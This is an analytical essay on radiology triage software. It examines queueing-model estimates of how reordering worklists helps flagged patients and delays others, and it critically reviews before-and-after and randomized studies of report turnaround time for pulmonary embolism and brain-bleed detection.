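| Not diseased, flagged | 90 | 9.3 | −30.7 | −2,759 |
| Not diseased, unflagged | 810 | 46.7 | +6.7 | +5,451 |

The last column adds up to zero. Half of the saved minutes go to patients whose flags are false alarms.

Patients with the disease still save 27 minutes on average, while the average patient without it waits 43 minutes instead of 40. This trade-off may be worse than it would be if everyone in the second group were healthy. "Not diseased" only means that a patient doesn't have the condition this software looks for, and some of these patients may have something just as urgent.

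An unflagged patient's extra wait depends on the share of scans that the software flags, f, and on utilization, u:

extra wait = wait without software × uf / (1 − uf)

For this device, the delay to other patients is 15 seconds when u is 0.3, 6.7 minutes at 0.8 and 17 minutes at 0.9. Triage delays other patients longest in the departments where it saves the most time.

Waits can fall for every group of patients only if radiologists get through the list faster. A triage device alone does not speed up their reporting. At a Singapore hospital, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, combined a reordered list of chest X-rays with a tool that drafted the reports. The median time to produce a report fell from 2 minutes to about half a minute. The mean time from the start of a reporting session to a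 finished report fell in every urgency category, including normal X-rays, where it fell from 826 minutes to 88. The researchers attributed the gains among less urgent patients to the faster reporting.

### Is a missed patient no worse off?

When the FDA authorized ContaCT, it reasoned that the software added no risk for patients whose blockages it missed, because their usual care would continue. Whether that holds for other devices depends on who receives the alert.

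ContaCT alerts a specialist and leaves the radiologist's queue alone, so a missed patient in the example still waits 40 minutes.

If the software reorders a shared list, the missed patient waits 47 minutes instead of 40. If radiologists also interrupt their current reading for each flagged scan, the wait rises to 48 minutes, including any time the patient's scan is set aside partly read. The FDA's reasoning fails in this case, though the harm is modest in this example.

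Some devices leave the reading list unchanged but notify the radiologist who is working through it. If the radiologist responds by opening the flagged scan, the effect on other patients is the same as if the device had reordered the list, even though the notification resembles a parallel alert.

Manufacturers' summaries can obscure these delays. Innolitics' *a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025) reproduces the clearance summary for a2z Radiology AI's software, which flags seven findings on abdominal CT. In the summary, the company wrote that neither its device nor the predicate "de-prioritizes cases". That is true in the sense that the software never marks a scan as less urgent. But the company also wrote that a suspect case receives attention earlier than it would under standard care. With a fixed number of radiologists, some other case must then wait longer.

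A patient with the target disease can still expect to benefit from the device before its result is known. In the example, the patient has a 90% chance of waiting 31 minutes less and a 10% chance of waiting 7 minutes more. A patient with a different urgent condition is much less likely to benefit, because the device shortens their wait only if it flags their images by mistake.

Average turnaround times also don't show the longest delays. In the Hamburg simulation of chest X-rays by Baltruschat and colleagues, the mean turnaround for normal X-rays rose from 80 minutes to 114. The longest turnaround for a pneumothorax rose too, because missed cases fell behind flagged ones. Reducing the share of missed cases to 5% for each finding lengthened it further, from 1,178 minutes to 1,293. That setting produced many more false alarms, which put more scans ahead of the few patients the software still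 missed.

A limit on waiting time worked better. Any X-ray that exceeded it went to the front of the list, whatever the software had found. The mean turnaround for a pneumothorax rose by only three minutes, and the longest fell to 979 minutes, though this was still above the 890 minutes in the simulation without triage. A hospital can add such a rule without changing the software.

### Several devices in one queue

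Many hospitals read scans for several urgent conditions from one list and may run a separate triage device for each condition. In 2025, Mastrianni and colleagues extended QuCAD to cover such lists. Their program, multi-QuCAD, groups patients by disease and estimates how much time each group gains or loses. They wrote that they knew of no earlier work that quantified the delay to patients whom the software moves back, but Baltruschat and colleagues had reported a version of this measurement five years earlier.

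Multi-QuCAD offers two rules for ordering flagged scans. Under the *priority* rule, all flagged scans form one group, and radiologists read them in order of arrival. Under the *hierarchical* rule, the user ranks the diseases by urgency, and each scan takes the rank of the most urgent disease that any device has flagged on it. Radiologists then read scans falsely flagged for the most urgent disease before scans correctly flagged only for other diseases.

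The paper has four scenarios, each with one radiologist. The first three use brain scans, of which 30% are CT angiograms and 70% plain head CTs:

1. One device flags blocked large arteries on the angiograms. Some of the head CTs show a subdural hemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and its outer covering), and no device looks for it.
2. A second device flags subdural hemorrhages.
3. The devices are the same, but some patients have a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which neither device targets.
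4. Four devices look for four of nine unnamed diseases.

For illustration, the researchers ranked the blocked artery as most urgent, then the subarachnoid hemorrhage, then the subdural hemorrhage. They set the reading time at 30 minutes and took each device's sensitivity and specificity from the averages for 12 cleared devices, which were between 91% and 94%.

The study reports most of its results as charts. The next table shows the results of applying the queueing formulas to the study's inputs at a utilization of 0.8, with radiologists interrupting their work for flagged scans. Without any software, patients wait two hours on average.

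| Change in mean wait (min) | Blocked artery | Subdural | Subarachnoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | −109 | +7 | – |
| Scenario 2, priority rule | −102 | −104 | – |
| Scenario 2, hierarchical rule | −107 | −102 | – |
| Scenario 3, priority rule | −102 | −104 | +24 |
| Scenario 3, hierarchical rule | −107 | −102 | +24 |

The second device helps subdural patients a great deal and delays patients with a blocked artery by a few minutes. Subarachnoid patients fare worst, because they have the second most urgent condition but the software puts most of them behind patients with the third. Ranking the diseases doesn't help them, since a rank has no effect unless a device flags the scan. If radiologists finish the current scan before opening a flagged one, every figure in the table shrinks by a fifth.

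A manufacturer can isolate the effect of one device by running the simulation with and without it. Adding the subdural device to a department that already has the artery device raises the subarachnoid patients' delay from 7 to 24 minutes. The manufacturer would miss this increase if it looked only at patients with the disease its device targets.

Looking only at the target disease can also make a useless device seem good. In the first scenario, suppose the software flagged every angiogram. The flags wouldn't help the radiologist tell which angiograms showed a blockage, but every angiogram would move ahead of the head CTs in the queue. Patients with a blocked artery would save about 110 minutes, slightly more than with the accurate device. The delay for subdural patients would rise from 7 minutes to 47, close to the roughly 50 minutes that Mastrianni and colleagues report at that extreme.

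In the fourth scenario, waits fell for patients with the four diseases that had a device. Waits also fell slightly for patients with one of the other five diseases, because two devices with high false-alarm rates analyzed the same group of scans and often flagged patients with that disease by mistake.

The third scenario probably overstates the danger to patients with subarachnoid hemorrhage. Its accuracy figures come from devices for brain hemorrhage in general, which would also flag many subarachnoid bleeds. A physician who suspects such a bleed may also mark the scan as an emergency. According to the FDA's description, multi-QuCAD can include emergency scans, which go ahead of all other scans. The risk is greater for patients with an urgent condition that the software is not designed to detect and the physician does not suspect.

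These delays also haven't been checked against hospital data yet. Checking them would require identifying every condition on a reading list and recording when each scan arrived, when a radiologist opened it and when the report was finished. Mastrianni and colleagues could not get that data. They also assumed that one disease doesn't make another more likely. Reading some scans sooner almost certainly delays others, because capacity is fixed, but the size of the delay in a real department is uncertain.

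### Software that flags many findings

One way to address the problem in the third scenario is to look for more conditions, and manufacturers are starting to do this, especially for CT of the abdomen and pelvis. According to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio* (2026), a2z-Abdo-Triage, cleared in September, flags ten findings, including appendicitis and injuries to the liver, spleen and kidneys. The same article reports that a2z-Omni-Triage, which flags nine findings, followed in November and brought the company's total to 26. The number of distinct conditions is smaller, because hydronephrosis (swelling of the kidney from blocked urine) and aortic aneurysms each appear on two of the company's three lists with different definitions.

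More findings mean more flags, and priority is worth less when more patients have it. In the ten-minute example at a utilization of 0.8, with radiologists finishing the scan in hand, the mean waits are:

| Share of scans flagged | Flagged scans (min) | Unflagged scans (min) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7 | 43.5 |
| 18% | 9.3 | 46.7 |
| 30% | 10.5 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| 70% | 18.2 | 90.9 |
| 100% | 40.0 | – |

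As the software flags a larger share of patients, at first it mostly lengthens the wait for those it doesn't flag. Raising the share from 10% to 50% adds less than five minutes for flagged patients and 23 minutes for the others. If the software flags everyone, the queue is in the same order as it would be without the software.

Each finding that a device checks for adds its own false alarms, so the share of scans flagged can rise quickly. The summary for the seven-finding a2z device lists specificities between 88.6% and 98.1% at its balanced settings (or, for hydronephrosis, the only setting listed). If errors on different findings were independent, the software would wrongly flag about 29% of scans that showed none of the seven at these settings, and 54% at the most sensitive setting for each finding. The true shares are probably lower, because one poor scan can set off several false alarms,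 and a2z's test set had more sick patients than a normal list. But even at the balanced settings, false alarms for free air, which can mean a perforated bowel, would alone flag about 11% of these scans.

The same calculation applies to the newer devices. If every finding had a specificity of 95%, the ten-finding device would wrongly flag 40% of clean scans and the nine-finding device 37%. At 98%, the shares would be 18% and 17%. A hospital that ran all three a2z devices would flag 41% of clean scans even at 98%. But these are shares of abdominal CTs. If those made up a quarter of a mixed list, a 40% rate would flag a tenth of the whole list, and much of the delay would fall on patients whose other kinds of scan were waiting to be read.

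Aidoc sells a competing product. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system* reports that the product covers 14 conditions in one workflow, with a mean specificity of 98% for the 11 new ones. On its website, Aidoc writes that high specificity means a case that jumps to the top "most likely belongs there". Whether it does also depends on how many patients have one of the conditions. If all 14 findings had a specificity of 98%, the errors were independent and one scan in five had a relevant finding, only about half of the flags would be correct. Aidoc also reports roughly a tenfold reduction in false alerts compared with older single-condition products, which would matter a great deal to patients whose scans are delayed by false alerts.

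Correct flags can also delay more urgent patients. The nine findings on a2z's latest list include a perforated bowel and a fractured tailbone. Under the priority rule, a radiologist would read the tailbone scan first if it arrived first. The hierarchical rule avoids this, but someone has to rank the findings. The seven-finding device returns a separate yes or no for each finding, so a hospital's worklist system could in principle apply such a ranking.

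I think broad coverage is still better than narrow coverage for most patients, provided specificity is high and the hospital ranks the findings, because some patients who would have lost time gain it instead. But as devices cover more urgent conditions, patients with an urgent condition that no device covers are likely to wait longer.

### Interruptions, ignored alerts and unflagged scans

The models leave out how radiologists react to the software. Under the interrupting rule, switching between scans takes no time in either FDA program. In the ten-minute example, a radiologist would break off a reading four or five times in an eight-hour shift, about half the time for a false alarm. If the radiologist needed two minutes to find their place again after each interruption, the mean wait for unflagged patients would rise from 48 minutes to about 56. Total waiting would then grow, because the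 interruptions would take up reading time.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts when too many are false. When a radiologist ignores the flags, other patients are no longer pushed back in the queue, but sick patients' scans are no longer read sooner. The alerts still distract the radiologist, who has to take a moment to dismiss each one.

There is little direct evidence on either effect for triage devices. The Singapore study provides indirect evidence on a related problem, false reassurance, in which a radiologist reads a scan less carefully because the software found nothing. Radiologists in the study removed at least one of the software's suggested findings in 46.7% of cases but added a finding the software had not flagged in only 3.1%. When the software had classed an X-ray as normal, the median time to open it, read it and finalize the report fell from 2 minutes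 to 12 seconds.

Both results could occur without radiologists trusting the software too much. The software may flag too many findings but miss few, and a normal X-ray gives radiologists almost nothing to write. The radiologists were also reading the same X-rays for a second time, after a four-week gap. But Sridharan and colleagues designed their study to measure speed rather than accuracy, so their results cannot rule out that radiologists simply trusted the software when it flagged nothing. Their system also showed radiologists its findings and a heat map, which a triage device is not allowed to do.

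A missing flag is evidence that a scan doesn't show the disease, so it is tempting to rely on. In the example, 10% of all scans show the disease, but only 1.2% of unflagged scans do. However, a flag can also be missing because the software produced no usable result. In a2z's test of its seven-finding device, three of 678 scans failed quality control, and the company left them out of the accuracy figures.

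Some supporters of triage want radiologists to use the flags as a second look. Radiology Business' *Radiologists debate the merits of AI for work list triage* describes two opposing opinion pieces in which experts wrote that automation could catch subtle findings that people miss under pressure. Using the flags this way is close to the diagnostic use that the FDA lists as a risk. If radiologists then took less care over unflagged scans, a patient whose finding the software missed would wait longer and get a worse reading.

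### What a net measure would report

Adding up the changes in waiting time across all patients doesn't give a useful net measure, because the total is always zero when capacity is fixed and reading times are equal. QuCAD's mean time saved for diseased patients avoids this problem, but it combines patients the software detects with those it misses and excludes patients without the disease.

A more informative result would keep the groups separate and use the same workload for each. For the third scenario under the priority rule, it would have three lines per 1,000 scans:

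| Group | Patients | Change in mean wait (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Target disease, flagged | 172 | −113 |
| Target disease, missed | 12 | +34 |
| Other urgent condition (subarachnoid hemorrhage) | 37 | +24 |

The earlier table does not show the 34-minute delay for missed patients because much larger time savings for the other patients with the same diseases outweigh it.

Multi-QuCAD can already produce the third line, but the special controls don't expressly require manufacturers to report it. Mastrianni and colleagues argue that a full assessment of a device's benefits and risks should include patients outside its target group. Among patients with one of the three urgent conditions in this scenario, far more gain time than lose it, and those who gain time gain more minutes each than the others lose. But about 77% of all patients on the list go unflagged and wait about 34 minutes longer. Whether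 the gains justify the delays depends on how much a longer wait harms patients such as those with a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which a queueing model can't estimate.

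## Report turnaround time in hospitals

Hospitals record when a scan ends and when its first report appears, so report turnaround time is the easiest way to check whether they save the time that a queueing model predicts. It is an imperfect check because turnaround also includes the time spent reading the scan and writing the report, which triage software isn't meant to change. Studies of turnaround, most of which tested Aidoc's software, report savings from zero to more than five days.

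### Before and after BriefCase in Chicago

The FDA scientists who developed QuCAD worked with colleagues at the University of Chicago to test its predictions against real turnaround times. Their study, *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, covers January 2018 to April 2022. The hospital began using Aidoc's BriefCase for pulmonary embolism about 23 months into that period. Aidoc did not fund or take part in the study.

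The team analyzed 11,252 chest CT angiograms from adults with a suspected clot, 4,694 taken before the software was introduced and 6,558 after. Radiologists found clots in 623 of the earlier scans and 1,060 of the later ones. For these positive scans, the team measured the time from the end of the scan to the first sign-off by either a resident (a doctor in training) or a staff radiologist. The team defined work hours as weekdays from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m.

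| Turnaround for positive scans (min) | Before | After | Saving (95% confidence interval) | QuCAD's prediction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours, mean | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 (5.85 to 38.6) | 29.6 (23.2 to 38.1) |
| Work hours, median | 35.4 | 22.4 | 13.0 | – |
| Off-hours, mean | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 (1.8 to 2.6) |
| Off-hours, median | 24.7 | 26.0 | −1.3 | – |

The saving in work hours is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the software helped more in work hours than at other times is weaker. The two mean savings differ by 19.4 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 41 minutes, calculated from the published intervals.

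Much of the 22-minute mean saving came from shortening very long delays. In work hours, the slowest 2.5% of positive scans took at least 425 minutes before the software was introduced and at least 199 minutes afterward. The median, which these scans barely affect, fell by 13 minutes, so the mean overstates what a typical patient gained. The mean may still be the better guide to harm if patients are harmed mainly by the rare seven-hour delays.

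### How the team chose QuCAD's inputs

The team took its workflow figures from 527,234 archive records for radiologists whose work included reading embolism scans. A new scan arrived every 2.17 minutes on average during work hours and every 3.19 minutes off-hours.

Residents took an average of 12.1 minutes to read embolism scans with a clot, 11.4 minutes for those without and 6.1 minutes for all other scans. The team estimated these times from the gaps between closing one scan and closing the next, excluding gaps of over an hour and days on which a resident handled fewer than 30 cases. The average for scans with a clot comes from only 15 residents.

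The accuracy figures came from BriefCase's clearance summary, but the specificity needed an adjustment, because QuCAD assumes that the software reads every scan in the queue. BriefCase reads only embolism scans, and the radiologists' list also held chest X-rays and many other images. Entering the false-alarm rate of 10.1% unchanged would have moved a tenth of those other scans up the queue as well. The team therefore spread the false alarms over the whole list:

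adjusted false-alarm rate = (1 − specificity) / (1 + R)

R is the number of other scans for each embolism scan without a clot. The adjusted rate of 0.206% implies an R of about 48. The team adjusted prevalence the same way. Clots appeared in 15.0% of embolism scans but 0.319% of the whole queue.

According to the queueing formulas, the false-alarm adjustment changes the time saved for patients with clots by less than a minute. It matters much more when estimating the delay for other patients, because the unadjusted rate would put about 20 times as many scans ahead of them.

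The main predictions assume three radiologists. With the other inputs, that gives a utilization of about 0.95 in work hours and 0.64 off-hours.

### Moving along the ROC curve

The team also estimated the effect of a stricter or looser threshold. It drew an ROC curve through BriefCase's published accuracy, assuming that scores followed normal distributions, then used QuCAD to model work hours at 1,000 points along the curve.

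If the software flags no scans, it saves no time. As the threshold for flagging a scan falls, the time saved rises quickly at first, because the software catches many more clots with few extra false alarms, and then levels off. If the threshold falls further, false alarms fill the front of the queue and the time saved shrinks, returning to zero when the software flags every scan.

That last point applies only to software that flags the entire queue. If BriefCase flagged every embolism scan, it would flag only about 2% of the Chicago list. According to the formulas, patients with clots would wait slightly less than they do with the real device, as in the earlier example of software that flagged every angiogram. In this model, a hospital could get the same benefit without AI by reading all embolism scans first.

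### Why the match with QuCAD is weaker than it looks

Both predictions fall inside the confidence intervals for the observed savings, and the team concluded that the model agreed with the hospital's data. But the range for the work-hours prediction, 23.2 to 38.1 minutes, includes only random variation between simulation runs and leaves out the much larger uncertainty about the inputs.

The predicted saving depends most on staffing. Radiologists told the team that the department typically had three to four people on site to read embolism scans. With four during work hours, the formulas predict a saving of about two minutes instead of 30. The team could rule out the two-minute estimate only because it already had the hospital's results. Someone using QuCAD before installing the software would not have known which estimate was closer.

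Using the average arrival rate creates a similar problem, because the rate varies from day to day. On about two-thirds of days, the mean gap between scans in work hours was between 1.59 and 2.72 minutes. With a gap of 2.72 minutes, three radiologists would have a short queue and the software would save about four minutes, but with a gap of 1.59 minutes, scans would arrive faster than they could read them.

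The model also predicts the change in turnaround better than it predicts total turnaround. Without the software, the formulas give an average wait of about 35 minutes in work hours and 2.4 minutes off-hours. Adding 12 minutes of reading gives a turnaround of roughly 47 and 15 minutes, but the hospital recorded 68.9 and 44.8. Something outside the model, perhaps phone calls, teaching or late sign-offs, added 20 to 30 minutes. If it added the same amount with and without the software, it would not affect the saving. But it accounted for most of the off-hours turnaround, so the accurate prediction of a two-minute saving is weak evidence that the model describes how that department works at night.

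### Missing scans and a pandemic

The team started with 16,579 scans and dropped 5,327 of them, almost a third, because their turnaround times were negative. Staff entered the time each scan ended by hand, while the reporting system recorded the sign-off automatically. If a technologist entered the end time late, the report could appear to have been signed off before the scan ended.

The rule removes fast reports more often than slow ones, so applying it to both periods doesn't guarantee a minimal effect on the saving, contrary to what the team argued. Suppose a technologist enters the end of the scan 20 minutes late. A report that took 25 minutes appears to have taken five, and one that took 15 minutes appears to have been finished before the scan ended, so it is excluded. If the software sped up reports, the rule would have removed more of them from the period with the software, and the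 true saving would be larger than 22 minutes. A change between the periods in how promptly technologists entered the times could have biased the result in either direction.

Late entries probably affected the remaining scans too. In both periods, 2.5% of positive scans during work hours had a turnaround of about two and a half minutes or less, which is hard to believe because residents took 12 minutes to read this type of scan.

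The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The later period began around December 2019, so nearly all of it fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. Staffing, the mix of patients and the number of other scans could have changed. Among the analyzed scans, the share from outpatients fell from 11.1% to 7.1%, and the share with a clot rose from 13.3% to 16.2%. The team could have checked whether turnaround also fell for embolism scans without a clot. A similar fall would have suggested a cause other than the software, since BriefCase flags few of those scans.

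### The other embolism studies

Three other teams studied scans that doctors ordered for a suspected clot. Schmuelling, Franzeck and colleagues (*Deep learning-based automated detection of pulmonary embolism on CT pulmonary angiograms*, 2021) found no statistically significant reduction in any interval they measured in an emergency department. According to the Chicago paper, their mean saving in turnaround was 7 minutes.

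Batra and colleagues, in Dallas, compared the same months, October to March, in two successive years, which removes seasonal differences. According to their abstract, which Aidoc reproduces on its website, mean waiting time for positive scans fell by 12.0 minutes and turnaround time by 12.2 minutes. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reported that reading time stayed at about 26 minutes. These results are to be expected if the software only changes the order in which scans are read.

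Rothenberg and colleagues at the University of Alabama at Birmingham found more mixed results. AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* reports that mean waiting time for positive scans fell from 21.5 minutes to 11.3, but interpretation time rose from 27.7 to 31.9. The fall in turnaround was not statistically significant, so measuring only waiting time would have overstated the benefit.

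In *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Detection and Worklist Prioritization Reduces Time to Diagnosis* (2023), Topff, Ranschaert and colleagues studied incidental clots at a cancer center with a backlog of unread scans, 97% of them from outpatients. Median turnaround for scans with a clot fell from more than five days to about two and a half hours. Savage and colleagues also studied incidental clots and found no significant change in turnaround overall, but Diagnostic Imaging reported that it fell from 73.6 minutes to 48.4 in the emergency department.

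| Study | Design | Scans | Interval measured | Turnaround for positive scans, without → with software (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmuelling and colleagues | Three successive periods | 1,808 | Reading, communication and later steps | No significant change |
| Batra and colleagues | Same months, successive years | 2,501 | Scan completed to report available | Mean 59.9 → 47.6 |
| Rothenberg and colleagues | Two successive phases | 1,526 | Report turnaround | Mean about 52 → 44 (p = 0.11) |
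| *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* | Before and after | 11,252 | Scan completed to first sign-off | Mean 68.9 → 46.7 (work hours), 44.8 → 42.0 (off-hours) |
| Topff and colleagues, incidental clots | Three successive periods | 11,736 | Scan on worklist to final report | Median 7,772 → 148 |
| Savage and colleagues, incidental clots | Two successive phases | 4,649 | Report turnaround | No significant change (p = 0.26) |

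### Brain bleeding and a randomized trial

A small trial in Rochester, New York, has the strongest design. Wismüller and Stockmaster (2020), in *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time*, ran Aidoc's software on 620 consecutive head CTs over 14 days. The software found signs of bleeding in 122 of them, and the system randomly showed or hid the flag for each one on the radiologists' worklist. Radiologists couldn't tell a hidden flag from a negative result, and the same radiologists read both groups' scans during the same two weeks.

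Mean turnaround was 73 minutes for the 66 scans with a visible flag and 132 minutes for the 56 with a hidden flag. The researchers reported p < 0.05, but they used a one-sided test, which does not account for the possibility that flags slow reports down. The published standard deviations, 143 and 193 minutes, give a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 121 minutes for the difference. The trial therefore suggests that the software saves time, but it is unclear whether the saving is a few minutes or two hours.

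A larger trial of this kind is feasible. In *Re-defining Radiology Quality Assurance (QA)* (2022), the same group randomly hid flags during a 47-day study of 1,936 scans, though to check the accuracy of reports rather than their speed.

Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced machine learning in action*, compared flagged scans with unflagged ones. Their software upgraded routine head CTs to "stat", or immediate, when it detected bleeding. The median time to report was 19 minutes for the upgraded scans and 512 minutes for other scans that stayed in the routine queue, so the comparison mostly measures how much faster that health system read stat scans than routine ones. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), a systematic review, nevertheless describes this as a fall in median time from 512 minutes to 19. A more recent review,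 *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, still cites the result as real-world evidence.

*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021), also conducted at the University of Chicago, compared how long flagged and unflagged head CTs waited before a radiologist opened them. The average difference was 604 minutes for outpatients, 38 minutes for inpatients and 13 minutes for emergency patients, though the difference for emergency patients was not statistically significant.

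O'Neill and colleagues tried three ways of presenting the software's results. According to the library record for *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (2021), a commentary on their work, neither a pop-up widget nor a flag affected waiting or turnaround times. When the software moved scans up the list, the wait, adjusted for queue length, was 12.0 minutes for positive scans and 15.5 minutes for negative ones.

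Two larger studies of turnaround had different results. Davis and colleagues studied the effect of marking likely bleeds across a health system in *Machine Learning and Improved Quality Metrics in Acute Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2020), and turnaround fell from 67 minutes to 59, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*. Savage and colleagues evaluated an Aidoc product on nearly 10,000 head CTs at Birmingham, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Enesco's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* reports nearly identical mean turnaround times with and without the product.

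| Study | Comparison | Scans | Interval measured | Result, without → with flag or software (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbabshirani and colleagues | Routine scans against upgraded ones | Three months of routine scans | Time to report | Median 512 → 19 |
| Wismüller and Stockmaster | Flag hidden or shown at random | 122 positive, of 620 | Scan available to first report | Mean 132 → 73 |
| Davis and colleagues | Without and with software | 24,996, according to *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* | Report turnaround | 67 → 59 |
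| O'Neill and colleagues | Negative against positive scans | – | Adjusted waiting time | 15.5 → 12.0 with reordering |
| Ginat | Unflagged against flagged scans | 8,723 | Scan completed to first opening | Mean 674 → 70 (outpatients), 390 → 352 (inpatients), 85 → 72 (emergency) |
| Savage and colleagues | Without and with software | Nearly 10,000 | Report turnaround | Mean 147.1 → 149.9 |

Some recent work doesn't measure time saved. For example, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) describes a gap of about 59 minutes between the software's and the radiologists' interpretation times as a potentially important gain. Comparisons in manufacturers' early clearance summaries have the same weakness.

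### How much does workload explain?

The Chicago team suggested that differences in workflow explain the conflicting results. The four results for suspected clots appear to fit this explanation very well. The software saved more time where mean turnaround without it was longer: 3 minutes in Chicago during off-hours (44.8 minutes without the software), 8 in Birmingham (about 52), 12 in Dallas (59.9) and 22 in Chicago during work hours (68.9).

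The time saved is the turnaround before the software minus the turnaround with it, so an unusually slow "before" period raises both the starting point and the saving. Turnarounds with the software were all between 42 and 48 minutes. Triage may have removed most of the avoidable wait, or slow departments may have drifted back toward their normal turnaround, and before-and-after data can't show which happened.

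The four results may be consistent with each other. A true saving of ten minutes everywhere would fall inside both Chicago confidence intervals and the Dallas interval of 0.6 to 26.0 minutes, and it is close to the Birmingham estimate. The results appear to disagree largely because small, noisy studies are labeled either "significant" or "not significant".

Workload is a much more convincing explanation for the very large saving at the cancer center, because software can save days only if scans wait in a queue for days. Other hospitals have such queues too. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* reports an average CT turnaround of 4.5 days at a London hospital trust, with peaks of over 20 days. It suggests that software could allow same-day diagnosis, which is a projection but a plausible one for the flagged scans.

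A report can take a long time even when the scan spends little of it in the queue. Savage and colleagues found that AI triage saved no time for brain bleeds, even though reports took nearly two and a half hours. Much of that time may have gone to steps that flagging a scan can't shorten.

The best evidence on when triage software saves time comes from comparisons within one hospital, because the software and the radiologists stay the same. Physicians already move some scans up the queue by marking them urgent, and the software mostly helps the scans left at the back. In Dallas, the wait for positive scans ordered as routine fell from 43.7 to 15.3 minutes during regular hours, more than twice the overall saving. O'Neill and colleagues also found the largest effect for routine orders. Ginat attributed the small difference for emergency scans to radiologists already reading them quickly. The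 usual wait for scans not marked urgent may therefore predict the software's benefit better than how busy the hospital is.

### How much does design explain?

In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of other changes can be mistaken for effects of the software. Before introducing AI, Topff and colleagues tested a period in which radiologists screened new scans for clots themselves. Median turnaround for positive scans fell from 7,772 minutes in the first period to 4,983, a drop of almost two days. But when the team compared positive scans with negative ones in each period, it found no evidence that human screening had helped. Turnaround most likely fell because the whole backlog had shortened. With the software, positive scans were reported much sooner than negative ones, so this comparison did support a benefit from AI.

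Comparing flagged with unflagged scans avoids bias from changes over time, but it overstates the time saved because triage makes unflagged patients wait longer. In the busy one-radiologist department from the earlier sections, flagged scans wait 9 minutes and unflagged ones 47, a gap of 37 minutes. Every scan would have waited 40 minutes without the software, so the true saving for flagged scans is 31 minutes. The two groups of patients also differ. In Ginat's study, the software flagged 41% of inpatient scans, probably because many were follow-up scans of known bleeds.

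Whether a study reports the mean or the median can matter more than either bias. In Ginat's study, the mean wait for inpatient scans was 38 minutes shorter for flagged scans than for unflagged ones, a statistically significant difference, but the median was 298 minutes for both groups.

Excluding scans can also make the software look more effective than it is. The Dallas team left out 223 scans from the later period because the images never reached the program. If those scans contained clots as often as the others, the time saved per patient with a clot would have been about 10 minutes instead of 12. At the cancer center, the software failed to process 7.3% of scans in live use, compared with 0.8% when the team ran it on old scans. Two of the unprocessed scans showed clots.

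Turnaround time can miss benefits too. At the cancer center, radiologists working without AI had overlooked 45% of the incidental clots that the study later identified. For those patients, turnaround was measured to the completion of a report that didn't mention the clot. With the software, radiologists overlooked one of 38. That improvement came from using the program as a second reader, with a heat map, rather than purely as triage.

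### Did radiologists act on the flags?

QuCAD assumes that a radiologist turns to a flagged scan at once. At the cancer center, the software took a median of 3 minutes to process a scan, but the median time until a radiologist opened a correctly flagged scan was 62 minutes. That delay of about an hour mattered little compared with a wait of five days, but in most emergency departments it would have eliminated the benefit.

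In Dallas and Birmingham, waiting time for positive scans fell by a third to a half. Software that catches 90% of clots would remove close to 90% of the wait if radiologists always responded immediately. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since a radiologist may reasonably finish the current scan first. Ginat adds that radiologists could preview the flagged image and postpone the scan if the bleed seemed small or the alert seemed false. Ginat also reports that the difference between flagged and unflagged scans varied widely among radiologists.

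How a flag appears probably matters, but the evidence is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues found that only reordering the worklist worked. But waiting time halved in Birmingham, where the software wasn't integrated with the worklist, and the Rochester trial used flags alone.

Residents' involvement also affects turnaround. Hall (2023), in *Study Shows Mixed Results with AI Software for PE Detection*, reported that once Rothenberg and colleagues removed scans that residents had read first, turnaround in Birmingham was 40.8 minutes without the software and 39.6 with it. In the study of incidental clots by Savage and colleagues, the saving in the emergency department was 25.2 minutes, and interpretation time fell by the same amount. The researchers suspected that alerts prompted senior radiologists to check residents' drafts sooner. If so, the benefit is real but unrelated to the reading queue,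 and a hospital without residents shouldn't expect it. Mansuri, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Report Interpretation Times for Radiology Residents*, set out to study interpretation time separately because few data on it exist.

### Evidence that other hospitals can use

A study should report at least how many scans arrived and how many radiologists were reading at different times of day, along with reading times and the share of scans that physicians had already marked urgent. Without these details, other hospitals can't tell whether a result such as the 22 minutes in Chicago would apply to them.

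A study of turnaround time should separate waiting from reading, as the Dallas and Birmingham teams did, and state whether turnaround ends with a resident's draft or the final report. Automatic timestamps would avoid the negative times that made the Chicago team lose a third of its data. The main result should include scans that the software missed or never processed, and give medians and the longest delays as well as the mean. Measuring the time between an alert and the opening of the scan would show whether radiologists responded. The study should also report results for unflagged patients separately. The 2024 systematic review found that neither of the triage studies it covered had examined possible harm to them.

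Above all, a study needs a comparison group from the same weeks. Scans without the target disease are convenient, but imperfect because triage can delay them. Studies can also use other types of patient. For example, Petry, Lansky and colleagues (2022), in *Decreased Hospital Length of Stay for ICH and PE*, used three control groups, including patients with hip fractures, to study length of stay. Matching calendar months across years, as in *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, removes seasonal effects but not the effects of staff changes between years.

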